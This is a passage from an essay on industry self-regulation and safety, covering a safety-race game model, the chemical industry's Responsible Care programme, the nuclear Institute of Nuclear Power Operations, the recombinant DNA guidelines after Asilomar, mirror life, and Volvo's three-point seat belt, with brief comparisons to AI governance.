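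The prize is so large that running costs hardly matter, which makes the main result easy to derive. Let *p* be the chance that an unsafe team escapes disaster. Two safe teams share the prize. Two unsafe teams also share it and reach it *s* times as fast, but they keep it only with probability *p*, so the pair does better by being safe if *ps* is below 1. Suppose a team can't tell what its opponent will do and treats both choices as equally likely. Safety brings it ½ of the prize against a safe opponent and nothing against an unsafe one, while cutting corners brings it *ps* against a safe opponent and *ps*/2 against an unsafe one. It therefore prefers safety only if *ps* is below ⅓. If cutting corners makes a team one and a half times as fast, then at any risk of disaster between 33 and 78 percent, teams cut corners although both would do better by being safe. Below that range both teams gain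 by taking the risk, and above it they choose safety without outside pressure.

Han and colleagues first let teams punish any unsafe opponent by slowing it down. When punishment was effective and took little from the punisher, it also stopped teams from taking risks that were worth taking. The researchers then let pairs of teams promise each other to be safe, with punishment only for those who broke the promise. This produced much more safety in the dilemma range without stopping teams from taking worthwhile risks. If punishment was weak, some teams promised and then cheated. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

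In the lower part of the dilemma range, a conditional strategy did best. Teams using it acted safely with partners that had made the same promise, punished those that broke it, and cut corners on safety with everyone else. Teams that acted safely whatever others did, the closest thing in the model to a unilateral commitment, did best only when the risk was high.

An important limitation of the model is that after a disaster the unsafe team loses its prize but nobody else is harmed. If disasters also hurt the public, fewer risks would be worth taking than the model implies, and leaving teams free to refuse the promise would look less attractive. The model also assumes that a team can tell when its partner has cheated.

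### Responsible Care: promises without penalties

The American chemical industry asked companies to promise improvements but did not punish those that fell short. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to adopt it. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. Companies graded their own progress, and the association expelled none of them. One of its board members described the approach as gentle persuasion with no force behind it.

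King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox took the emissions figures from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants must report.

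Some chemicals are far more dangerous per pound than others, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by the smallest spill that a company must report to the authorities. This threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of the most toxic chemicals counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

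Members had been dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, which isn't surprising, since a firm with a bad record has more to gain from a respectable label. But they improved more slowly afterwards. Non-members' average yearly reduction in total emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by less than 2. When King and Lenox looked only at how firms' relative performance changed as they joined or left, they found no significant effect. They are therefore more confident that membership did not make firms better than that it made them worse.

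The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same ten years. Lenox attributed the clean-up mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This is about as good a statistical case as there is for the view that incentives decide, because emissions fell sharply while the whole industry was under pressure, and a voluntary code made no detectable difference among its members. King and Lenox also raise the possibility, which they can't rule out with their data, that the programme drew attention to the firms outside it and so helped to clean those up.

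Responsible Care may have done more to prevent accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a cut of 69 percent. Because firms choose whether to join, they used differences in how hard regulators pressed firms over pollution. Such pressure makes a firm more likely to join, and they assume it has no other effect on accidents. That assumption may be wrong, because a firm under pressure from regulators may also run its plants more carefully. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, which would still save about $180 million a year.

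If the effect on accidents is real, the two-firm game may explain it. An explosion wrecks the firm's own plant and injures its own workers, so a firm gains by learning from other members how to prevent one. Routine emissions, by contrast, mostly harm the neighbours.

The association overhauled the programme in 2002. By then, laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the activities in the original programme, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). From 2005 the association also required members to be certified by outside auditors. The published version of the same paper (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary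 self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 plants over the same years and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents. These results suggest that a lack of checking was not the programme's main problem.

The auditors certify that a company has a system for managing safety and pollution and can show progress with it, but they don't require any particular level of emissions. That probably explains much of the disappointment. King is more positive, citing a federal report in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that credits the research with Lenox for helping Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The two studies of certification give little support to that claim.

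### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear operators also police themselves voluntarily, with much better results. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The President's Commission on the accident concluded that obeying government rules does not guarantee safety, and that the industry must also set and police its own standards. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member.

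INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other utilities. The team compares how the plant runs with standards that the industry helped write, then presents its findings to the chief executive in person. INPO also rates the plant and keeps the report confidential. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, writes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that INPO can take its complaints about a poor performer as far as the company's board, and that its pressure can lead to new executives or even a shutdown. A plant's rating also affects its insurance premium and coverage.

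Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which engineers call scrams, fell from 7.3 per plant in 1980 to "virtually zero" in 1997, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998). The 1997 figure may be a median, since the government's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results* gives an average of 0.64 per reactor in 1999 and 0.29 in 2008. By any of these figures, scrams fell by about 90 percent or more. Radiation exposure per reactor also fell by 70 to 79 percent between 1980 and 1997, depending on reactor type. But scram counts are an imperfect measure of safety. In 1989 INPO's president wrote to the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that too much emphasis on such counts could lead operators into unsafe practices, according to an NRC staff paper.

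INPO's contribution to this improvement is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. The NRC also changed a great deal after the accident, and it credits safer operation partly to its own measures, such as placing at least two resident inspectors at each plant and requiring immediate notice of serious events. Operators also had money at stake. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million. At that price, seven scrams a year would cost a plant $70 million, so even a utility that cared only about profit had good reason to prevent them.

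#### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of how much INPO could achieve by persuasion. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a confidential letter to a committee of the owner's board. Austin (1988) forwarded the letter to the NRC on behalf of the owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company. INPO told the company's chief executive in December 1984 that the plant's performance was declining. A year later it called standards there "unacceptably low" and gave the plant its lowest rating. More letters and visits followed in 1986, and the NRC made similar complaints. The company drew up improvement plans, but Pate thought its managers were defensive, and the problems continued.

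On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. Staff interviewed by the company described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep. The NRC later imposed the largest fine ever for a utility (NRC, 1988).

INPO had identified the problem 27 months before the shutdown but could not get the company to fix it. Peach Bottom may be an unfair example, because INPO's reports are confidential and the public would probably never hear of a plant that improved after one bad rating.

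#### The regulator and the insurers

According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by Congress's auditors, INPO has no legal authority over utilities, and the NRC did not routinely use INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. Rees nevertheless judged INPO a success in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of the organization. King and Lenox draw on his work to explain why INPO did better than Responsible Care. INPO had fewer companies to deal with, and government regulation limited competition among them. It also had the NRC behind it, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

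Devanney, a blogger with a low opinion of the NRC, thinks insurance mattered more. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, all reactor operators share the cost of a very large accident at any one plant, so each has a financial interest in how the others behave. Devanney adds that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The two accounts differ on which incentive mattered more, but both suggest that INPO would have been much weaker without any such incentive to back it.

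The case for incentives doesn't show that they would have been enough without INPO. The NRC and the Price-Anderson Act both existed before the 1979 accident, yet the utilities had not set up anything like INPO. Devanney concedes that they recognized their shared liability "belatedly", after the accident. The NRC might not have done INPO's job, since its chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Incentives can explain why utilities put up with INPO for decades, but somebody still had to build an organization whose staff knew what to look for in a control room.

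New reactor companies are now deciding whether to join INPO. Camacho reports that in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, although another, Oklo, hoped to join within the year. Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because it didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Meanwhile, the NRC was planning fewer inspections of existing plants, which Nieh justified by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. Insurers may push the new companies to join, because they consult INPO's standards when deciding whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

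## The view that organizations matter when rule-makers follow: recombinant DNA

INPO could only persuade plants, but it probably achieved more because the NRC could shut them down. People who hold the third view think this arrangement is typical. They argue that a single group seldom changes a field by example alone, because everyone else still has the same reasons to leave the safeguard out. But a group can work out a usable rule for someone with the power to impose it. Legislators and funding agencies often want to act on a new danger but don't know what to require. In the game between two firms, the group would design the safeguard and the rule-maker would add the penalty that makes it worth using. Some AI companies hope that lawmakers will take up their safety frameworks.

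If this view is right, a group's effect depends on what the rule-maker would have done without it, which might be nothing, the same thing later, or something worse. Recombinant DNA is probably the best example. In 1971, one laboratory at Stanford privately postponed an experiment. Five years later, the main American funder of such research required everyone it funded to follow detailed safety rules that scientists had largely drafted.

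### The technique and the fear

Recombinant DNA is DNA that somebody has joined from different sources. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, in addition to their chromosome. An experimenter uses an enzyme to cut open plasmids and to cut the DNA of another organism, such as a toad, into pieces. The cut ends stick to each other, so some of the loops close again with a piece of toad DNA inside. The experimenter puts these loops into bacteria, which copy the toad DNA every time they divide. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), puts the foreign DNA at less than a thousandth of the DNA in these bacteria.

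The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria there, including some that cause disease. Scientists feared that their experiments might give the bacterium antibiotic resistance, the ability to make a toxin, or genes from a tumour-causing virus, and that it would then leave the laboratory inside a researcher's body. Many people in the field were biochemists with little training in handling germs. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, recalls that they moved cultures by sucking them into a pipette, with a cotton plug to protect the mouth. But nobody had shown that any of these accidents could happen.

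### From one laboratory to a condition of funding

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Janet Mertz, one of his graduate students, began work on the virus in December 1970, according to Yi (2025), and proposed putting the combined DNA into bacteria. When she described the plan at a course the following June, Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted colleagues, couldn't be certain his staff would be safe, and postponed the part that involved *E. coli*, a decision he had full authority to make, but only for his own laboratory.

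His example did not stop others. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), showed a fairly easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, and other laboratories wrote to ask for their plasmids. According to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg told the magazine that he "was really shocked".

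Private agreements did little better. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, was reluctant to share his unusual hybrids of SV40 and another virus unless recipients agreed to take precautions. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, wanted samples for his laboratory and told Lewis the ways he could force him to hand them over. The NIH later backed a written agreement for anyone who received such viruses, but Fredrickson reports that some researchers broke it.

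In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire heard about Cohen and Boyer's results and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy asked Berg to form a committee. In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The committee admitted that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

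The 11 signers had prestige and the academy's endorsement, but they could not punish anybody, and no government had told them to act. Physicists had set a partial precedent in 1939 and 1940 by keeping work on nuclear fission out of the journals. Berg's committee intended to rely on voluntary compliance only briefly. In the same letter, it asked the director of the NIH to appoint a group to write guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

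#### Asilomar

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the scientists, about 150 from 13 countries, and the NIH paid most of the bill. The discussions were often bad-tempered. Watson, who had signed the letter, called for an end to the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. On the last morning the scientists voted on a statement that the organizers had written overnight. Four or five voted against it, including Watson and Cohen, who had also signed the letter.

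The central idea of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* is that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment. The organizers described four levels, ranging from wearing laboratory coats and not eating or smoking at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. Fragments of DNA from mammals and birds required the second-highest level because they might contain unknown viruses that could infect people. Most DNA from frogs or flies required only the level below. The scientists also agreed to put off some experiments, such as those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

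Their most original contribution was biological containment, which Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist at Britain's Medical Research Council in Cambridge, promoted at the meeting. Scientists would use bacteria and plasmids that could hardly survive outside the laboratory, rather than relying only on walls and filters. One group of participants stayed up that night and by morning had a design for a safer virus to carry the DNA.

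#### The NIH guidelines

The conference had no power over anyone, but the NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. In June 1976 the NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, issued full guidelines with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using the ordinary laboratory strain of *E. coli*. At EK2, no more than about one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory, and at EK3 researchers had to confirm this by feeding the bacteria to animals.

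A litre of dense culture holds roughly a trillion bacteria, so even if only one in 100 million survived a spill, about 10,000 would remain. The guidelines therefore combined the two kinds of barrier, and scientists could sometimes strengthen one and relax the other. To copy random fragments of monkey or human DNA, for instance, they could use EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory or EK3 bacteria in a P3 laboratory.

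The NIH could enforce the guidelines because it paid for the vast majority of the research, as the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* points out. At first the guidelines bound only the scientists it supported, but the other federal agencies soon agreed to require them too, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The scientists supplied much of the content. Fredrickson writes that the report Watson had disliked at Asilomar later served as a template for the NIH's committee.

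### Who complied

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper Cook-Deegan wrote for a presidential commission on cloning, reports that no violation of the 1974 pause is known. That record is impressive, but the pause was fairly easy to keep. It lasted seven months and covered two types of experiment in a small field, while most other work continued. Scientists also get credit by publishing, so anyone who broke the pause would have had to reveal it to claim the result.

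The guidelines lasted longer and made research harder. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to travel to Porton Down, a British military research site, to find a suitable P4 laboratory. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated the samples. Despite the inconvenience of complying, Cook-Deegan counts only two known violations of the guidelines.

The first took place at UCSF early in 1977. The NIH's committee had approved a new plasmid, but the director had not yet certified it for use. Axel Ullrich, who was racing several other groups to copy the rat insulin gene, apparently took the approval as permission to start. He learned of the mistake at a laboratory meeting on 4 February but didn't destroy the bacteria until 19 March, after confirming that the experiment had worked. He then repeated it with a certified plasmid that was less safe. UCSF announced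 the success in May without mentioning the breach. The public learned of it from *Science* in September. Cook-Deegan thinks that earlier disclosure might have led Congress to pass a stricter law. The episode weakens the case for trusting scientists to police themselves, even though the experiment endangered nobody.

The second violation was deliberate and took place in 1980, when Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had assured both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA. His university's ethics committee had not approved the treatment, and rejected it the day after he finished. Although the experiments took place abroad, the NIH could still punish him by ending several of his grants. He also resigned as head of his department.

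The NIH could withhold a scientist's funding over a missing form. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who thought the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary, had no agreement with the NIH on file for some of his experiments. The NIH held up his grants for this work for five months, although investigators found that he had followed the safety rules throughout.

### Industry, Cambridge and Congress

The NIH could not use grants to enforce its guidelines on companies that didn't want the money. Boyer had co-founded one such company, Genentech, in April 1976, two months before the guidelines came out. That July, two senators urged President Ford to make sure everybody followed the guidelines, and in 1977 a committee of federal agencies recommended a law to cover private industry. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA that year, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

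Cook-Deegan gives several reasons for this. The NIH had added people from outside science to its committee, evidence was growing that the danger was small, and scientists had begun to produce useful results. Scientists also lobbied hard against the bills. Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, treats biomedical research in these years as an "affected industry", much like any other business facing regulation.

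Companies could therefore choose whether to comply. From January 1980 they could register their safety committees with the NIH and submit experiments for review, and Talbot reports that 51 had registered by 1983. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead describes federal agencies compelling private laboratories to follow the guidelines. Talbot's account is probably more reliable here, because he was an NIH official at the time and describes the voluntary scheme in detail. Companies were still under some pressure to comply, since they needed government approval to sell drugs and would have had a hard time defending themselves in court after an accident if they had ignored the accepted standard.

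Cities had the legal power that the NIH lacked. In 1976 the council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a board of residents with no prior knowledge of recombinant DNA, including a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and a former mayor who sold heating oil. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended that the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council made these recommendations law in February 1977. Several other cities and the states of New York and Maryland also gave the guidelines legal force.

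This is better evidence for the third view than the NIH's own decision, because the NIH had been close to the scientists all along. Cambridge's council was suspicious of them, and its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was one of their best-known critics. The city still used the scientists' rules in its law, largely because no others were comparably detailed.

#### Looser rules

In June 1977 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that added DNA could not make it cause disease. The NIH revised its guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting some entirely. It also set up a procedure for anyone to propose changes. Over the next few years it amended the guidelines about every three months, usually to relax them.

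Fredrickson had wanted guidelines partly because a law would have been much harder to revise, according to the National Library of Medicine. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that an agency could not properly regulate research that it was also paying for. The conflict of interest was real, though in this case later evidence supported the looser rules. The safety protocols agreed at Asilomar still apply in the United States and have strongly influenced rules elsewhere, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Money and murder*.

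### Conscience, law or money

In the flattering account of these events, scientists saw a danger and restrained themselves. In a more sceptical account, they acted to keep outsiders from regulating them, and the rules held because the NIH controlled their research funding. Each account fits a different part of what happened.

The sceptical account explains the early years poorly. When Berg postponed his experiment in 1971, hardly anybody outside the field knew about it, and no legislator was threatening to intervene. The same was largely true when the committee wrote its letter in 1974. Scientists who wanted to avoid regulation would have done better to keep quiet, because it was the letter that alerted the public. Fredrickson writes that by restricting themselves, the scientists risked the freedom their work depended on.

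By the time of Asilomar, the threat of regulation clearly mattered. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. One described how courts might hold them liable for accidents, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of their experiments. Fredrickson, who drew on the conference tapes and interviews with participants, writes that this strengthened their resolve to finish what they had begun. The next morning they approved the statement. As evidence that the threat produced the agreement, this is closer to what Collier calls a straw in the wind than a smoking gun, because the organizers had planned from the start to end with an agreement. The threat could also work against agreement. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, feared that the recommendations would turn into legislation, and he voted against the statement.

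After 1976 the fear of Congress is easier to document. According to Cook-Deegan, Fredrickson's position was that scientists who disliked the NIH's committee should look at what Congress had in mind. Cook-Deegan also thinks that scientists complied at first because they were worried about the hazard, and later because they understood that a breach could lose them the public's trust.

The effect of the money is harder to judge, because nobody tried the guidelines without it. The cases of Thomas and Cline show that the NIH was willing to use its power. But the pause held for seven months without any formal penalty, and privately funded scientists generally followed the guidelines too. Goodwill was probably enough for a short pause, but it seems less likely that it would have kept teams competing for the insulin gene to the rules for years.

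Vermeer suggests that governance like that used for genetic engineering might suit AI that is widely accessible but potentially very dangerous. The comparison is weakest on funding. Private investors and customers pay for most work at the leading AI companies, so a public agency could not impose safety conditions on most of that work through grants.

### The hazard that proved small

Talbot writes that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and no actual hazard had appeared. In an earlier study, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found the first fears largely unfounded, though it didn't consider the techniques "totally without risk", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics* (1981).

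If the harm avoided per year is close to zero, so is the effect on safety, however early the rule came and however many people obeyed it. The near-perfect compliance with the pause is evidence that scientists would hold back, but it doesn't show whether holding back would have contained a real danger. If the fears had been justified, a single careless laboratory might have been enough to cause a disaster.

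Fredrickson replies that a fair judge of Asilomar should disregard how things turned out, because the scientists could not have known. This defends their decision well, but doesn't change the size of the effect. A better reply is that the accident-free experience came mostly from experiments that the rules allowed. The scientists had put off the ones that worried them most and did some of these later, with better containment and more knowledge. The lack of accidents therefore can't show that doing everything at once in 1974 would have been safe.

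The largest effect may have been on the research itself. Cook-Deegan thinks a rigid law would have been a serious mistake, given how useful recombinant DNA became. Without the letter and Asilomar, the public might have first heard about the technique from a newspaper exposé in 1976, and Congress might then have passed one of the stricter bills. The restrictions might have taken many years to undo. If so, the scientists' main achievement was to get a rule that the NIH could relax as soon as the evidence came in. But their publicity also helped prompt the bills, so even this credit is uncertain.

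### Mirror life

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary. About 300 people attended, this time including many ethicists, lawyers and security specialists as well as scientists. They discussed several technologies and wrote separate appeals instead of voting on one set of rules. Mirror life was the topic most like recombinant DNA in 1974.

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins and DNA, which are attractive as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. The same property could make a whole mirror organism very dangerous. Immune systems recognize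 germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science*. They included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been working towards a mirror cell herself and had stopped, much as Berg had. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and recommended that nobody try to build one unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe. Like Berg's committee, it immediately appealed to funders, asking them to declare that they would not pay for such work.

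The 2024 group's request was in one way more demanding than that of Berg's committee. The committee wanted a pause until scientists had worked out suitable containment, whereas the 2024 group did not think that even engineered safeguards would make mirror bacteria safe enough to create. But the 2024 request was easier to accept, because no laboratory was close to creating them and few careers depended on doing so. The main disagreement has been over how far short of a living mirror cell research should stop. Ting Zhu, a Chinese biochemist who makes mirror-image enzymes, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror molecules.

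Berg doubted that the method used in 1975 would work as well again. In 2008 he wrote in *Nature* that most of the scientists at Asilomar had worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies with commercial interests. A later attempt to limit gene editing in human embryos supports his doubts. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit, led by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo before safety questions were settled. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in China, announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison about a year after their birth.

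## Would it have happened anyway? The three-point seat belt

The three views disagree about what would have happened if an organization had done nothing. The seat belt is a good test of them because several groups were working on belts in the 1950s, and American officials have since estimated how many lives belts saved. The familiar story is that the Swedish carmaker Volvo invented the modern belt in 1959, gave away the patent and saved a million lives.

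In a press release for the three-point belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo (2009) estimated that the belt had saved more than a million lives, though it noted that nobody collects such statistics for the whole world. The estimate is plausible, because seat belts of all kinds had saved about 330,000 people in the United States alone by 2012. But Volvo would deserve credit for all of the million only if drivers everywhere would otherwise have gone on without belts.

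### Who invented the belt

A three-point belt combines a lap strap with a diagonal chest strap and attaches to the car in three places. The idea of using both straps was old by 1959. Nils Bohlin, the engineer who designed Volvo's belt, wrote in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt* (1977) that a Frenchman named Leveau had patented such a harness in 1903. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, applied for a patent on a combined shoulder and lap belt in February 1951 and received it in 1955. Bohlin's American patent, *Safety belt*, cites theirs.

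The work in Sweden began at Vattenfall, the state-owned power company. It had about 1,500 vehicles, and its staff had many more road accidents in 1954 than in 1953. Vattenfall asked the carmakers that supplied it to fit belts, but they showed little interest because they thought belts would make motorists believe that driving was dangerous. It then gave the job to two of its engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, who used a crane to lift and drop cars with dummies inside. They settled on a single diagonal strap across the chest, which became the most common belt in Sweden and much of Europe and remained so until the mid-1960s.

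The belt reached Volvo through a personal contact. Stig Lindgren, a surgeon who advised Vattenfall on vehicle safety, knew Gunnar Engellau, who became head of Volvo in 1956, and urged him to put belts in cars. Volvo soon sold the diagonal belt as an accessory and in 1958 made it standard on certain models. Its accident investigators found that the belt protected people fairly well, but that wearers could slide under it, or be thrown out if a door burst open. According to Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo*, a relative of Engellau had died in a crash partly because of such faults. Engellau hired Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and asked him to design a better belt. Volvo applied for a Swedish patent on 29 August 1958, and a year later a dealer in Kristianstad received the first car with Bohlin's belt as standard equipment.

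In a 1981 paper, *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, Bohlin thanked Odelgard and Weman for the pioneering work on which later designers built. Andreasson and Baeckstroem (2000) go a little further in *The Seat Belt*, a history that Vattenfall published. They count three-point belts as part of Vattenfall's research, which it ended in 1959 because it thought the industry could carry on alone.

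Bohlin's 1981 paper also mentions two Swedish rivals. Saab tried a three-point harness for racing in 1956, and the belt maker Klippan, then called Ottoson, applied for a patent on a three-point belt in 1957, a year before Volvo did. Several people were working on much the same thing, as with most of the famous inventions on Potter's list. If Volvo had not developed its belt, Swedish drivers would very probably still have been able to buy some kind of three-point belt by the early 1960s.

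### What Bohlin's design improved

Without Bohlin's design, the belt would not have been as good. Bohlin explains in his patent that earlier belts with two straps passed much of the load on the chest strap to the back of the seat. In a crash, the seat back could bend forward or the whole seat could tear loose, and the strap also pressed down on the wearer's spine. Bohlin attached the whole belt to the body of the car. A single strap runs from a mounting behind the shoulder, across the chest to a buckle beside the opposite hip, then across the lap to the floor. Because the strap slides through the buckle, one adjustment tightens both parts, and the wearer can fasten it with one hand.

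The position of the buckle mattered most. Klippan's belt had an extra length of strap between the buckle and the floor, so its straps formed a Y and the buckle lay against the wearer's abdomen. The lap strap could ride up from the hip bones into the belly and cause serious injuries. Bohlin fixed the buckle to the car below the hip, so his straps formed a V with its point at the floor and the lap strap stayed on the pelvis. By 1981 he estimated that Volvo had investigated some 50,000 accidents, about half of them with belted occupants, and had found very few abdominal injuries from the belt, all minor.

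Other researchers doubted at first that the three-point belt was much better than simpler ones. *Value of Belts* (1968), an article in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*, mentions a British report that found little significant difference between three-point and diagonal belts. In 1976 the Dutch road-safety institute reached a similar conclusion about three-point and lap belts. Bohlin objected that the Dutch researchers had grouped good three-point belts with poor ones and had too few severe injuries to compare.

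Later American data support him. Kahane estimates that lap belts reduce deaths among front-seat occupants of cars by 27 percent and three-point belts by 45 percent. Ford had offered lap belts as an option from 1956, so it makes more sense to compare Volvo's belt with a lap belt than with no belt. On that comparison, the three-point design accounts for 18 of the 45 percentage points, or two-fifths of the reduction.

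### The free patent

Accounts differ on when Volvo let others use the design. Volvo Cars says it opened the patent immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* puts the decision around 1963, when all new Volvos had the belt. Neither cites a licence or an announcement that would settle the date. Iowa's transport department incorrectly wrote that Volvo never patented the design (Iowa DOT, 2024).

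Other companies were slow to use the design even when it was free, which makes the date less important. Klippan kept its Y-shaped belt until 1964. Volkswagen made three-point belts standard in 1968, and German rivals such as BMW and Mercedes apparently did too. That year, American carmakers fitted separate lap and shoulder belts in all new cars. They did not all change to a single continuous belt until a federal rule required one from September 1973, at least ten years after Volvo made its design available. Separate belts were awkward, and only about 15 to 25 percent of people who fastened the lap belt also fastened the shoulder belt.

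Volvo Car UK credits the free patent with speeding up laws that required carmakers to fit belts. That is hard to believe of the United States, where the law at first accepted a different design. The free patent saved carmakers the royalty, but they still had to pay for the belts and, in the 1960s, consider whether belts would put off customers. Volvo therefore removed only a small part of the cost of its safeguard, whereas Let's Encrypt removed nearly all of the cost of its own.

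### From 28,000 accidents to a mandate

Volvo may have had more influence through its data. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) compared belted and unbelted front-seat occupants of Volvos that had crashed in Sweden. Nearly all the cars had three-point belts, but occupants had fastened only 26 percent of them. Unbelted occupants died at speeds as low as 12 miles an hour, but no belted occupant died below 60.

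The Press gives the number of deaths as 51, with three of the dead wearing belts. The 74 percent without belts therefore suffered 48 deaths, and at the same rate the other 26 percent would have suffered about 17 without theirs. Three died, which would mean the belts saved about 14 people. This estimate is probably too high, because careful drivers are more likely to wear a belt, and some of the dead may have been in back seats, where few people had belts. If belts prevent 45 percent of deaths, they saved about eight of the 17. The study covered a year of accidents, so by either figure Volvo was saving roughly ten of its own customers a year in Sweden, or fewer if they would otherwise have worn a diagonal belt. Lemelson-MIT's statement that the study credited the belt with thousands of lives by 1967 is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

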